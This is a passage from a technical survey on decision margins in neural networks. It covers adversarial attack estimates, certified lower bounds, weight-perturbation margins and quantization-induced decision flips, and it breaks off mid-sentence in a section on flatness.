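A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change to the input x that flips the decision. Any change it finds moves x across the boundary, so the size of that change is an upper bound on the margin. If the attack finds no such change, we learn nothing about the margin.

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, applies the first-order estimate repeatedly. In ℓ2 it works like this:

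1. At the current point, compute the gap to every rival class and the gradient of each gap.
2. Divide each gap by the length of its gradient and pick the rival with the smallest result.
3. Step straight to the place where the linearised gap to that rival is zero.
4. If the class hasn't changed, go back to step 1 from the new point.
5. Once it has changed, stop. The sum of the steps, stretched slightly to make sure of crossing, is the perturbation.

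DeepFool's repeated steps correct estimates that fall short of the boundary, because the attack continues until it crosses, but they don't correct estimates that go too far. On the circular boundary of the earlier example, where the linear formula gave a distance of 0.75 instead of 0.5, DeepFool jumps from (0.5, 0) to (1.25, 0) and stops there because the class has changed.

FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack that Croce and Hein published in 2020, keeps working after it has crossed:

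1. Linearise the gaps at the current point and choose the nearest linearised boundary, as DeepFool does.
2. Find the point of that flat boundary nearest to the current point, and also the point nearest to the original input, keeping pixels in their valid range.
3. Move slightly past each of them and take a weighted average, mostly of the first. The second pulls the search back towards the original input.
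4. If the new point has a different class, record its distance when it is the smallest so far. Then shrink the perturbation by a tenth, which moves the point back towards the original input.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, and if possible restart from random points near the input.

On the circle, with Croce and Hein's standard settings, the first pass lands at about 1.29 and the backward step returns to 1.21. The second pass linearises at that point, where the slope gives a much better estimate of the distance to the boundary, and lands at 1.012. The recorded distance is then 0.512, compared with a true margin of 0.5.

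FAB can still converge to a part of the boundary that isn't the closest to the input. On the two-unit network, both attacks start at (−0.2, 0.2), where the gradient in x₁ is zero, so they move to (−0.2, 1), at distance 0.8. No small move along the boundary from that point reduces the distance to the input, so FAB stays there. A restart that begins where x₁ is positive would find the boundary point at distance 0.44. Restarts therefore matter a lot, but one can't know when enough have been made.

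Theunissen and colleagues use a general-purpose optimiser instead. For each rival class, they minimise the distance from x subject to the two logits being equal, accept a point when the logits differ by at most 0.001, and keep the nearest point over all rivals. With 10,000 training images per network and networks of many sizes, they had 8.91 million problems to solve, which they spread over 240 processor cores. The distribution of margins had a long tail of large values, so the average overstates the typical margin. Deliberately mislabelled images had much smaller margins than clean images in the same network. The optimiser may not find the nearest point, because the problem isn't convex.

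### How good the attacks are

Two attacks on the same image can be compared without knowing the true margin, because the smaller distance is always the better estimate. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) used this to score attacks in *AttackBench*. They ran 102 attack implementations and recorded the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. An attack scores 100 if it matches that distance on every image, and close to 0 if its distances are far too large. They also included attacks built for a fixed perturbation size, using a search that doubles or halves the size and then narrows it down.

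The table gives the ℓ2 scores of the original DeepFool and FAB code on five CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | DeepFool | FAB | Best single implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.2 | 96.8 | 98.9 |
| Training for certified robustness | 58.0 | 84.1 | 88.7 |
| Adversarial training with calibrated confidence | 27.1 | 96.8 | 98.0 |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 50.0 | 93.6 | 98.4 |
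| Obfuscated gradients | 1.2 | 1.4 | 95.8 |

DeepFool estimates the margin poorly by today's standards, while FAB estimates it well on four of the five networks. The exception is the network in the last row, whose defence makes gradients uninformative. FAB still found an adversarial example for 93.6% of the images on that network, but this high success rate did not mean that its distances were accurate. Another attack showed that the boundary was far closer, so FAB's distances were too inflated to use as margins.

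An attack's results depend on its implementation as well as its method. Cinà and colleagues report that one strong ℓ1 attack scored 90.9 in its original code and about 26 in a popular library, where the default of five random starts used up the budget before the attack could explore smaller perturbations.

Scionis and colleagues published the most recent comparison in July 2026. They ran seven minimum-norm attacks against 30 defended networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and combined them by keeping the smallest distance found for each image. The seven don't include DeepFool or FAB, though FAB is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, their baseline. They chose the combination on 17 networks and tested it on the other 13. Limited to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, it was at least as close as AutoAttack to the best distances known on all 13 networks in ℓ1, on 12 in ℓ2 and on 10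 in ℓ∞. At the single ℓ∞ perturbation size that benchmarks normally use, AutoAttack did better by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

One of the largest differences was on an ImageNet network, which still classified 20.3% of images correctly under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 size of 3, but only 15.5% under the combined attack. Nearly 5% of the images therefore had a margin no greater than 3, even though AutoAttack had found no adversarial example within that distance.

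Scionis and colleagues also suggest a shortcut for comparing defences. They reject a new network if its curve after an attack that takes little computation is already below an established network's curve after one that takes a lot. They reason, correctly, that further attacks can only lower the new network's curve. But their conclusion that the new network is less robust at every perturbation size doesn't follow, because the established network's curve is also an upper bound, and an untried attack might lower it further. Proving that the established network is more robust would require a lower bound for that network.

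The same caution applies to using one attack to check another. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated input margins with FAB, then compared the share of correct images with an estimated margin above 8/255 with the robust accuracy measured using AutoAttack at that perturbation size. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 networks and 0.48 for CIFAR-100 networks. This is decent support for the estimated distances near 8/255, but the check isn't fully independent, because AutoAttack includes FAB, and it doesn't test distances far above or below that threshold.

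### CLEVER: an estimated lower bound

Let g(x) be the gap between the predicted class's logit and a rival class's logit at the input x. If this gap never shrinks faster than some rate K within a distance R of x, the rival's logit can't overtake the predicted class's within a distance of g(x)/K or R, whichever is smaller. The first-order estimate uses only the rate at x. A valid lower bound needs the largest rate anywhere within R of x, which is as hard to compute as the margin itself.

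The CLEVER score, which Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates that maximum by sampling. It draws batches of random points from the ball, measures the dual norm of the gap's gradient at each point and keeps the largest value in each batch. It then fits an extreme-value distribution to these batch maxima and uses the distribution's upper end point as the estimate of K. The score is the smaller of g(x)/K and R, minimised over the rivals.

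Goodfellow objected in the same year that CLEVER estimates a bound without proving it, and that gradient masking makes it overestimate the margin. Gradient masking occurs when the network's gradients are tiny or useless near the input although the boundary is close. In an extreme one-dimensional example, the score is 3 up to x = 0.5, drops to −3 over the next millionth of a unit, and stays there. If the input is x = 0 and R is 1, only one random point in two million lands on the drop. The gradient is zero everywhere else, so the estimated K is zero and CLEVER returns its cap of 1, although the true margin is 0.5.

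The objection seems to rule out using CLEVER as a guarantee. An attack that follows gradients would fail on the same function for the same reason, so its agreement with CLEVER isn't evidence that either is right. CLEVER may still be a reasonable estimate on a network with smooth, informative gradients, but one has to establish first that the gradients are informative.

### Lipschitz certificates

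A certified radius is a distance below which somebody has proved that the decision can't change. The simplest kind combines the flip inequality with a Lipschitz constant. If L bounds how much the logit vector can move per unit of ℓ2 input change, a change δ moves the logits by at most L‖δ‖₂. A decision with logit margin γ can't flip unless the logits move by at least γ/√2. The predicted class therefore stays the same for every δ shorter than

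γ / (√2 L).

Suppose L = 5 and γ = 3. The certified radius is 3/(√2 · 5), or about 0.42. If an attack on the same image succeeds with a change of size 0.9, the true ℓ2 margin lies between 0.42 and 0.9. A stronger attack might lower the upper bound, and a smaller valid L would raise the lower bound.

Ngnawé and colleagues omit the √2 when they write that the logit margin is at most L times the input margin, which would certify a radius of 3/5 = 0.6 here. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, also give the radius as the margin over L when they describe earlier work, though their own bound on changes in the margin has a constant in front of L. Dividing by L alone is correct if L limits how fast the gap between two logits can change, but not if it limits how fast the whole logit vector can change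 in ℓ2, which is how Ngnawé and colleagues define it. Under their definition, a network could lower the top logit and raise the runner-up by 5/√2 each per unit of input change. The gap would then close at a rate of 7.07 and reach zero at a distance of 0.42, inside the supposedly safe radius of 0.6.

The two-unit network's steepest gradient has length √10, so the certified radius at (−0.2, 0.2) is 0.8/√10, or about 0.25. The exact margin is 0.44, and DeepFool finds a distance of 0.8. The certified radius is smaller than the exact margin because the calculation uses the steepest slope all the way from the input, but the first unit switches on only after x₁ has risen by 0.2.

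In deep networks the usual way to get a valid L is to multiply the largest stretching factors of all the layers. This assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. If one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse, the product is 100, but the two layers together stretch no change by more than a factor of 10. Overestimating by a factor of 2 at each of 20 layers makes L about a million times too large. Zhang and colleagues describe numerical Lipschitz bounds on standard pretrained networks as vacuous. One can instead design a network so that L is small by construction, but such networks lose some accuracy on clean inputs.

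### Bound propagation

Bound propagation starts from the set of all inputs within a chosen radius of x and works forward through the network, computing a lower and an upper limit on every unit's value instead of using a single worst-case slope for the entire network. If the lower limit on the gap between the predicted class's logit and each rival's is positive, the method certifies the radius. A binary search then finds the largest radius that passes.

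In the method's simplest form, the limits are intervals. On the two-unit network, this certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.35, which equals the exact ℓ∞ margin only because the two hidden units depend on different coordinates. Intervals don't capture the dependence between units that share inputs. For example, suppose two hidden units both compute max(0, x) and the score is 1 plus the first minus the second. The score is always 1, so the margin is infinite. But for inputs within t of x = 0, interval arithmetic allows the first unit to be 0 while the second is t, so it certifies only radii below 1.

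Tighter methods bound each unit's value by linear functions of the input, so that the units' shared dependence on the input can partly cancel. A unit that stays on or stays off throughout the input region needs no approximation. For a unit that might switch, with an incoming value z between l < 0 and u > 0, the method replaces the ReLU curve with the area between an upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l), and a lower line, such as zero. Each replacement adds some slack, which builds up from layer to layer. A solver can remove a unit's slack by splitting the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. Splitting every unit that might switch gives the exact solution but takes exponential time, so stopping early saves time but leaves the bounds looser.

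### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gets ℓ2 certificates for networks of any size by changing the classifier. Given a base classifier f, the smoothed classifier predicts whichever class f returns most often when we add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input. Let p be the probability of the most common class, A, and p′ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed prediction can't change within the ℓ2 radius

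(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p′)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Since p′ is at most 1 − p, one can use the simpler and slightly smaller radius σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula σΦ⁻¹(p) gives the exact margin when the boundary of f is flat. If that boundary is at distance m from x, noise crosses it only when the noise's component toward the boundary exceeds m, so p = Φ(m/σ) and σΦ⁻¹(p) = m. By the theorem, the smoothed classifier is at least as robust with any other boundary shape that gives the same p.

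We don't know p exactly for a deep network, so we estimate it from noisy copies of the input and use a lower bound that holds with high confidence. The number of copies therefore limits the radius. If the network classifies all of 1,000 copies as A, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is above 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23 when σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, all classified as A, the radius is 1.9. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a prediction takes hundreds to thousands of passes through the network, which rules out real-time use. For ℓ∞, we also have to divide the radius by √n, so 0.64 on CIFAR-10 becomes about 2.9/255.

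The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier f can be far more fragile. For example, if f predicts A everywhere except in a slice 0.001 thick at distance 0.01 from x, its input margin at x is 0.01. With σ = 0.5, noise lands in the slice with probability below 0.001, so p is above 0.999 and the certified radius is over 1.5, more than 150 times the input margin of f. An upper bound from attacking f and a lower bound from smoothing f therefore can't be combined, because they bound the margins of different classifiers.

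### How wide the gap is on current models

On an ordinary pretrained network, the lower end of the interval is close to zero. Only the attack distance is then informative, and it tends to overestimate the input margin.

Zhang and colleagues replace the global L, which is too large to be useful, with estimates made near each input, and their results give a rough idea of how well a Lipschitz argument then works. Their detectors rely on the fact that an adversarial example within ε of a clean input is also within ε of the decision boundary, so its logit margin is at most √2Lε. Refusing every input with a margin that small catches all such examples. It also refuses every clean input whose Lipschitz certificate doesn't exceed ε, so the share of clean inputs refused shows how often the lower bound is too small to certify robustness at ε.

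For one of their detectors, which refines this rule with local information, the share at an ℓ2 size of 0.5 was 93.6% on a standard CIFAR-10 network and 32.2% after adversarial training in ℓ2. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because a local estimate of L can be too low and so does not count as proof. On the standard network, their detectors rejected every adversarial example in the tests, but the formal certificate covered only 62% to 82% of them.

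The upper bounds, which come from attacks, vary much less. Scionis and colleagues' combined attack scored on average between 98.9 and 99.6 out of 100 on the held-out networks, depending on the norm, where 100 means matching the smallest distances found by the entire pool of attacks. Every attack in the pool follows gradients, so close agreement doesn't rule out a nearer boundary that gradient-based attacks miss. For networks with informative gradients, the agreement probably means that attack distances are close to the true margins and that most of the remaining gap between the lower and upper bounds comes from weak proofs.

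## The parameter margin: how far the weights can move

A network's weights can change after training. Engineers round them to fewer bits to save memory, faulty memory chips corrupt them, and further training moves them. Formally, the parameter margin of an input x is

inf { ‖Δ‖ : the class predicted for x with weights θ + Δ differs from the class predicted with weights θ },

where θ is the list of weights that may move. Unless stated otherwise, sizes here are in the Frobenius norm, which is the ℓ2 length of all the weight changes written out as one list.

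In a deep network, the normalised margin, which some papers call the margin in parameter space, is the logit margin divided by a power of the size of the weights. In a ReLU network with k layers and no biases, for example, doubling every weight multiplies the logits by 2ᵏ, so the divisor is ‖θ‖ᵏ. The normalised margin can be computed without searching for a weight change, and it can rank inputs differently from the parameter margin, as it does for (2, 1) and (4, 0) in the linear example. From here on, "parameter margin" means only the smallest weight change that flips the decision.

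### The final layer

The parameter margin is easiest to calculate when only the final layer's weights may move. Suppose this layer receives a feature vector z of length 10. Each class has its own row of weights, and its logit is the dot product of that row with z. The top class leads the runner-up by a logit margin of 4.

1. A change to a row has the most effect on the logit when it points along z or directly against it. The cheapest way to close the gap is therefore to move the top class's row against z and the runner-up's row along it.
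2. If the two rows move by lengths p and q, the gap shrinks by 10(p + q). It closes when p + q = 0.4.
3. The Frobenius norm of the whole change is √(p² + q²), which is smallest when p = q = 0.2.

The parameter margin is therefore √0.08, or about 0.28. In general, a logit margin of γ gives a parameter margin of γ/(√2‖z‖), which here is 4/(√2 · 10).

The divisor √2‖z‖ is the same for every class, so the runner-up is always the nearest rival, which is not true for the feature-space margin. But the divisor varies from input to input. An input with a logit margin of 6 and features of length 20 has a final-layer parameter margin of 0.21, so a smaller change to the final-layer weights can flip its decision than for the input with a logit margin of 4.

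The parameter margin also depends on the norm used to measure the weight change. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, let every weight move by up to ε. They show that the gap between two classes can then change by at most 2ε‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute features, so the ℓ∞ parameter margin of the final layer is γ/(2‖z‖₁). If z consists of 100 features that all equal 1, this margin is 4/200 = 0.02. If z has a single nonzero feature, equal to 10, the margin is 0.2. The Frobenius margin is 0.28 in both cases.

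### The exact smallest change to an inner layer

Evans and Tanner solve a similar problem for a layer anywhere in the network. The layers before it turn the input into a vector z, the layer multiplies z by its weight matrix W, and the later layers turn Wz into logits. For a chosen set of target logits, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the later layers backwards to find an output of this layer that would produce the target logits.
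2. Subtract the current output, Wz. The difference d is how far the layer's output has to move.
3. Find the smallest matrix ΔW for which ΔW z = d. It is dzᵀ/‖z‖², and its Frobenius norm is ‖d‖/‖z‖.

No smaller matrix would work, because multiplying z by a matrix of Frobenius norm r gives a vector of length at most r‖z‖. A layer is therefore easy to disturb if its output needs to change only slightly or if its input vector is long.

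The theorem also covers several inputs at once, with a pseudoinverse in place of zᵀ/‖z‖². Changing one input's logits while keeping another's fixed can require a much larger weight change. Suppose a final layer receives (1, 0) from one input and (1, 0.1) from another, and we want to raise one logit by 1 on the first input. A weight change of (1, 0) is enough if the logit can also change on the second input. Keeping it fixed there requires (1, −10), which is about ten times as long. The parameter margin of a single input doesn't include this increase, since it lets the logits of other inputs change.

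Step 1 requires the later layers to be locally invertible, meaning that any small change to the logits can be produced by changing this layer's output. For smooth networks, Evans and Tanner require the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the layer's output to have full row rank. ReLU networks can violate this condition because, if every unit in a later layer is off, a small change to this layer's output has no effect on the logits. The theorem still applies if the inputs to the later ReLUs are positive both before and after the change and the remaining maps are invertible, because a ReLU doesn't change positive values.

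Even when the condition holds, the theorem gives the smallest change that produces particular logits, whereas a flip only requires some rival to overtake the top class. In their experiment, Evans and Tanner lower the top logit and raise the runner-up's, each by slightly more than half the margin, and leave the others unchanged. This is the best choice in the final layer. In an earlier layer, a different set of tied logits may require a smaller weight change, and several outputs of the layer may produce the same logits. The formula therefore gives an upper bound on that layer's parameter margin.

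The experiment used a five-layer network that sorts points on a plane into four classes. Its activation function, LeakyReLU, shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero, so it can be inverted. For one point, Evans and Tanner trained each layer in turn to change its predicted class, and they tried three strengths of penalty on how much the layer changed.

| Layer | Size from the formula | Largest trained change that failed to flip | Smallest trained change that flipped |
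|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.043 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.126 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.130 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.091 | 0.112 |

Every flip took a larger change than the formula gives. The test is tight for layers 4 and 5 but weak for layers 1 and 2, where no trained change came close to the formula's value. In layer 2, changes of 0.074 and 0.126 reduced the logit margin to 3.18 and 1.53. A straight line through these points reaches zero at about 0.17, below the formula's 0.198. This is only an extrapolation, but we would expect it if the formula is an upper bound for inner layers.

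### A lower bound for any set of layers

No closed formula exists when several layers move together. Evans and Tanner instead prove a lower bound, using the same argument as the flip inequality. If the logits of x move by at most L per unit of weight change, a change Δ can flip the decision only if γ ≤ √2 L‖Δ‖. The parameter margin is therefore at least

γ / (√2 L).

For the final layer alone, L is the length of z. With γ = 4 and ‖z‖ = 10, the bound is 4/(√2 · 10), which equals the exact value found above.

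In deeper networks, a value of L measured at one set of weights can be too small. The effect of one layer's weights is multiplied by the weights of the others, so the logits become more sensitive as the weights grow. Suppose class A has the logit v · max(0, ux), class B has a fixed logit of 1, and u = v = 0.5. At x = 1 the logit of A is 0.25, so the network predicts B with a margin of 0.75. L is 0.71 at these weights, and the formula gives a bound of 0.75. This bound fails because the classes tie at u = v = 1, which is only 0.71 away. Within a distance of 0.456 of the starting weights, L can be as high as 1.16, and using that value gives a valid bound of 0.456. When Evans and Tanner apply the theorem to a large image network, they estimate L from derivatives at particular weights, so their threshold is an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound.

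They also compared the bound with the weight changes they found by retraining a ten-layer linear network after changing the label of one of its 1,000 training points. These changes were never smaller than the bound, and they rose and fell with it from layer to layer. Retraining also had to fit the other 999 points, which could have made the changes larger than a flip alone requires. When they let layers 1 to k move together, the total change shrank as k grew. In general, letting more layers move can't increase the parameter margin, because the extra layers can stay unchanged. The parameter margin of the whole network is therefore at most the smallest of its single-layer parameter margins.

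### Rescaling one layer against the next

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every logit unchanged, because max(0, 10a) = 10 · max(0, a). This rescaling does change the parameter margin. In the same two-weight network, now with x = 2 and u = v = 1, the logit of A is 2, so the network predicts A with a margin of 1.

| Quantity at x = 2 | u = 1, v = 1 | u = 10, v = 0.1 |
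|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 1 | 1 |
| Input margin | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest change to u alone | 0.5 | 5 |
| Smallest change to v alone | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Smallest ℓ2 change to u and v together | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| The same change as a share of the length of (u, v) | 0.29 | 0.005 |
| Smallest r for which changing each weight by up to a share r of its size causes a tie | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Both networks compute the same function, but one has a parameter margin eight times as large as the other's. More extreme rescaling would make the parameter margin arbitrarily small.

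Dividing by the length of the whole weight vector makes the disagreement worse, because that length comes mostly from u, while the smallest change that alters the classification is to v. Measuring each layer's change as a share of that layer's own size works instead. The normalised margin likewise needs a divisor that treats the layers separately, such as the product of their sizes.

Layer-wise shares still have a weakness when there are many hidden units. Multiplying a single unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the layers' sizes unevenly. Measuring each weight's change as a share of that weight avoids this problem too, but then a weight of zero can never move.

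The figures for the five-layer network are absolute, so they don't show that its first layer is inherently the most robust. Dividing the first layer's weights and any biases by 10 and multiplying the second layer's weights by 10 would leave the function unchanged, but the formula's value would fall from 0.421 to 0.042 for the first layer and rise from 0.198 to 1.98 for the second.

As in the linear example, an absolute measure suits noise of a fixed size, while a relative one usually suits rounding, because the range of the weights in a layer or block sets the spacing between the permitted values. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 therefore scales their rounding errors by the same factors, so the rounded network still computes the same function as before. The absolute parameter margin would change even though the network's robustness to rounding had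 not.

### Worst-case and random changes

The parameter margin describes the most damaging change of a given size, and rounding and hardware noise rarely come near that. In the earlier example, the final layer has 100 features equal to 1 and a logit margin of 4. If its weights range from −0.3 to 0.3, rounding to 4 bits gives 16 levels that are 0.04 apart, so no weight moves by more than 0.02, which is exactly the ℓ∞ parameter margin. Rounding could reduce the gap between the top two logits to zero, but only if all 100 weights of the top class fell by 0.02 and all 100 of the runner-up's rose by 0.02. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.02 and 0.02, the gap changes with a standard deviation of about 0.16, so closing it would take a change of more than 24 standard deviations.

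If Gaussian noise of standard deviation s is added to every final-layer weight, the gap to the runner-up changes with a standard deviation of σ = √2 s‖z‖. The runner-up overtakes the top class with probability Φ(−γ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since γ/σ is the parameter margin divided by s, the worst-case and random measures rank inputs in the same order here. Random noise on n weights has a total length of about s√n, so it has to be √n times as long as the worst-case change for its typical effect on the gap to match γ. For a layer with 512 features and ten classes, that is about 72 times as long. To first order, the two rankings also agree when all the network's weights move, because both depend on the logit margin divided by the length of the gap's gradient with respect to the weights.

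Tsai and colleagues bound the worst-case effect of weight changes in earlier layers by multiplying by a norm for each later layer. The bounds guarantee that a small enough change is harmless, but they are loose for the same reason as a Lipschitz constant computed by multiplying layer by layer. Evans and Tanner judge these bounds far less precise than their own formula.

### Whether small logit margins flip first

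The logit margin doesn't measure how sensitive each input's logits are to the weights. It can predict which decisions will flip when the weights change only if that sensitivity varies less across inputs than the margin does.

*MCEL* tests a related claim about whole networks, that training for larger logit margins makes them more tolerant of bit errors. It modifies the cross-entropy loss by smoothly limiting each logit to between −100 and 100 and then subtracting a fixed amount from the true class's logit, so that logit needs a larger lead to get the same loss. The experiments flip random bits in the weights of networks trained on four image datasets. Bit errors can be much larger than rounding errors. Flipping the top bit of a 4-bit weight moves it by eight levels, while rounding moves it by at most half a level.

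With 4-bit weights and 1% of bits flipped, accuracy on the clothing images of FashionMNIST was 15.32% higher than with ordinary cross-entropy. The mean logit margin, also with 4-bit weights, was about 20 times as large as with ordinary cross-entropy on FashionMNIST and on a dataset of house numbers, and about three times as large on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Tolerance to errors was also lower on those two datasets. The benefit was smaller with 8-bit weights.

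Some of the growth in margins may come from rescaling, which would enlarge the effect of bit errors by the same factor. Rescaling alone wouldn't improve accuracy under bit errors, so the new loss must also have changed the networks in some useful way. These results compare average accuracy across networks, so they don't show which of a network's predictions flip first.

In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tracked individual decisions by reward models, which score a language model's responses, for instance to guide its training. A decision is which of two responses scores higher, and the margin is the difference between the scores, which corresponds to a two-class logit margin. They reduced the weights of eight models to 4 bits with several methods and compared decisions before and after on 2,985 pairs of responses. Between 1.1% and 12.3% of decisions flipped. Accuracy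 can barely change despite these flips, because changes for the better offset changes for the worse. In one model, 60 decisions changed for the worse and 59 for the better, and accuracy moved by 0.03 percentage points.

The flips were concentrated at small margins. Let σ now be the standard deviation, across all pairs, of the change in margin caused by rounding. In every combination of model and method, at least 88.9% of flips occurred where the original margin was below 2σ. This is stronger evidence of concentration for some models than for others, because the share of all comparisons below 2σ ranged from about 7% to 64%. Ranking comparisons by margin alone, which requires no cutoff, separated flipped from unflipped ones with an AUROC of 0.927. This ranking does not account for differences in sensitivity between inputs, because σ is a single number for each model and method.

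*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) found AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.99 for the same kind of ranking in compressed versions of a model that chooses among several options. Rounding to 8 bits left the margins almost unchanged, and the original margins explained essentially all the variation in the new ones (R² = 1.00). At 3 bits, R² fell to 0.39 and the margins dropped by about 1.23 on average. Part of that drop probably occurs because there are several competing options, and noise is likely to raise the score of at least one of them.

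Margins are less reliable for predicting how many decisions will flip. Shewale and colleagues predicted flips with the Gaussian formula Φ(−|m|/σ), where m is the original margin. For reward models, the formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations tested, typically by 20% to 45%. For language models that judge responses by answering "A" or "B", it sometimes predicted too few. One model flipped 37.6% of its decisions, compared with a predicted 23.6%, because some decisions flipped at margins of three to five σ. Rounding errors therefore don't always behave like Gaussian noise of constant size, even where the order of the margins is informative.

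A simpler estimate predicts well how often altering a language model changes, or flips, its choice of the next word or word fragment (token). *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 models with 802 altered copies, made by methods such as rounding, deleting weights or layers, and adding Gaussian noise to the weights. If small margins are spread evenly near zero with density ρ, and an alteration shifts the gap between the top two tokens by an average size D, about ρD/2 of the decisions should flip. The formula divides by two because only shifts towards a tie can cause a flip. For example, if 5% of tokens have margins below 1, spread evenly, and the average shift is 0.2, about 0.5% of decisions should flip. On the five text collections, the typical ratio of observed to predicted flips was between 0.93 and 1.09.

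Felicio also measured how far each method moved the gap between the top two tokens, relative to its effect on the whole probability distribution. For all the compression methods, this ratio was between 0.915 and 1.005 times the figure for Gaussian weight noise, so none was unusually effective at pushing the top two tokens towards a tie. Felicio also proves an upper limit on the number of flips, given how far the probabilities move on average, and the altered models typically reached 16% of that limit. Ordinary compression therefore behaves much more like random noise than like a worst-case change.

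Even so, a smaller overall error doesn't guarantee fewer flips. In one model that Shewale and colleagues tested, a more careful rounding method had about a third of the reconstruction error of simple rounding, yet it flipped 9.2% of decisions, compared with 7.0% for simple rounding. The careful method minimises reconstruction error without taking into account which decisions are nearly tied.

Further training also changes the weights, but neither at random nor in the way that would do the most damage. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares language models trained with two optimisers, the procedures that adjust the weights. For each model, it reports the correct token's average logit lead over the wrong tokens, divided by the spread of the wrong tokens' logits. This ratio was higher for Muon when the models had seen little data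 and higher for AdamW when they had seen a lot. The better balance between learning a new task and forgetting old material shifted from Muon to AdamW in the same way. The parallel is suggestive, but the ratio offers little protection for a single decision, because the paper's bound under Gaussian logit noise covers only the average share of wrong tokens that stay below the correct one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a guarantee of 99% would still allow about 500 to overtake it.

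## What stability to weight changes says about stability to input changes

A linear layer multiplies its weights by its input, so a change to either can produce the same change in the product. Many researchers have therefore expected networks that tolerate weight changes to tolerate input changes too. This reasoning holds for the first layer of a network but weakens in later layers and fails for some common measures of stability.

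### Turning an input change into a weight change

Suppose the first layer computes Wx and an attacker adds δ to x. The layer's output then changes by Wδ. Adding Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to the weights instead has the same effect on this input. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, use a general form of this identity, in which changing a layer's input from φ to φ + Aφ, for some matrix A, is equivalent to changing its weights from w to w + wA.

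The equivalent weight change has a Frobenius norm of ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖, which is at most ‖W‖‖δ‖/‖x‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Let m be the first layer's parameter margin. The ℓ2 input margin is then at least

m‖x‖ / ‖W‖.

For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), the lower bound m‖x‖/‖W‖ is 4.47 · √5/5 = 2, which equals the exact input margin. The bound still holds in a deep network, where W is the first layer's weight matrix, because the later layers depend on the input only through Wx. Rescaling the first layer against the second doesn't change the bound, since m and ‖W‖ scale by the same factor.

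A classifier can be stable to input changes without being stable to weight changes, because a weight change can move a layer's output in directions where input changes barely move it. Suppose the layer leaves the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.01, and the decision flips when the second output reaches 0.1. At x = (1, 0), a weight change of 0.1 can flip the decision, but an input change must be at least 10.

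Two further premises fail in many deep networks. The first layer must have separate weights for each input coordinate. A convolutional layer reuses the same weights at every position, so a change to one corner of an image usually has no equivalent weight change. For an inner layer, a small input change must produce only a small change in the features entering that layer. Suppose a final layer has features of length 10, a parameter margin of 0.28 and ‖W‖ = 2. The features must move by at least 1.4 to flip the decision. If the earlier layers can magnify input changes by a factor of 100, the guaranteed input margin is only 0.014.

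### Flatness is not a distance

Most research on this link measures flatness instead of the parameter margin. Flatness, the opposite of sharpness, is how little the loss changes when the weights change slightly. A common measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. The trace describes the loss near the current weights, usually averaged over a dataset, whereas the parameter margin is the size of the smallest weight change that flips the decision on one input. The loss can be flat near the current weights but steep a little further out, and it can also rise a lot without any decision flipping.

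Flatness limits how strongly a network responds to its inputs when the network fits its training data exactly under squared error. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) study this case in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*. The trace of the Hessian then equals the average squared rate at which the outputs respond to the weights. By the identity above, the rate at which the outputs respond to the input is at most ‖W‖/‖x‖ times the rate at which they respond to the first-layer weights. The training outputs equal their targets, so the gaps between outputs are fixed, and a low rate of response to the input implies a large first-order estimate of the input margin.

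The factor ‖W‖/‖x‖ varies so much between networks that Chen and colleagues sometimes found a negative correlation between input sensitivity and its bound, although sensitivity still rose with sharpness itself. When they summed the sensitivities and the bounds over all layers, the correlation was consistently positive. However, the summed sensitivity includes sensitivity to changes in hidden features, and someone who perturbs only the input can't choose those changes freely.

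Cross-entropy weakens the connection further. Its second derivatives vanish as the training loss approaches zero, however sensitive the network is.

### Relative sharpness depends on confidence

The trace of the Hessian changes when one layer is rescaled against the next, so Petzka and colleagues weight the second derivatives by the size of the layer's own weights. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, use a simpler version, relative sharpness, which is the squared norm of the final layer's weights times the trace of the Hessian for that layer. For cross-entropy and a single input, they derive the closed form

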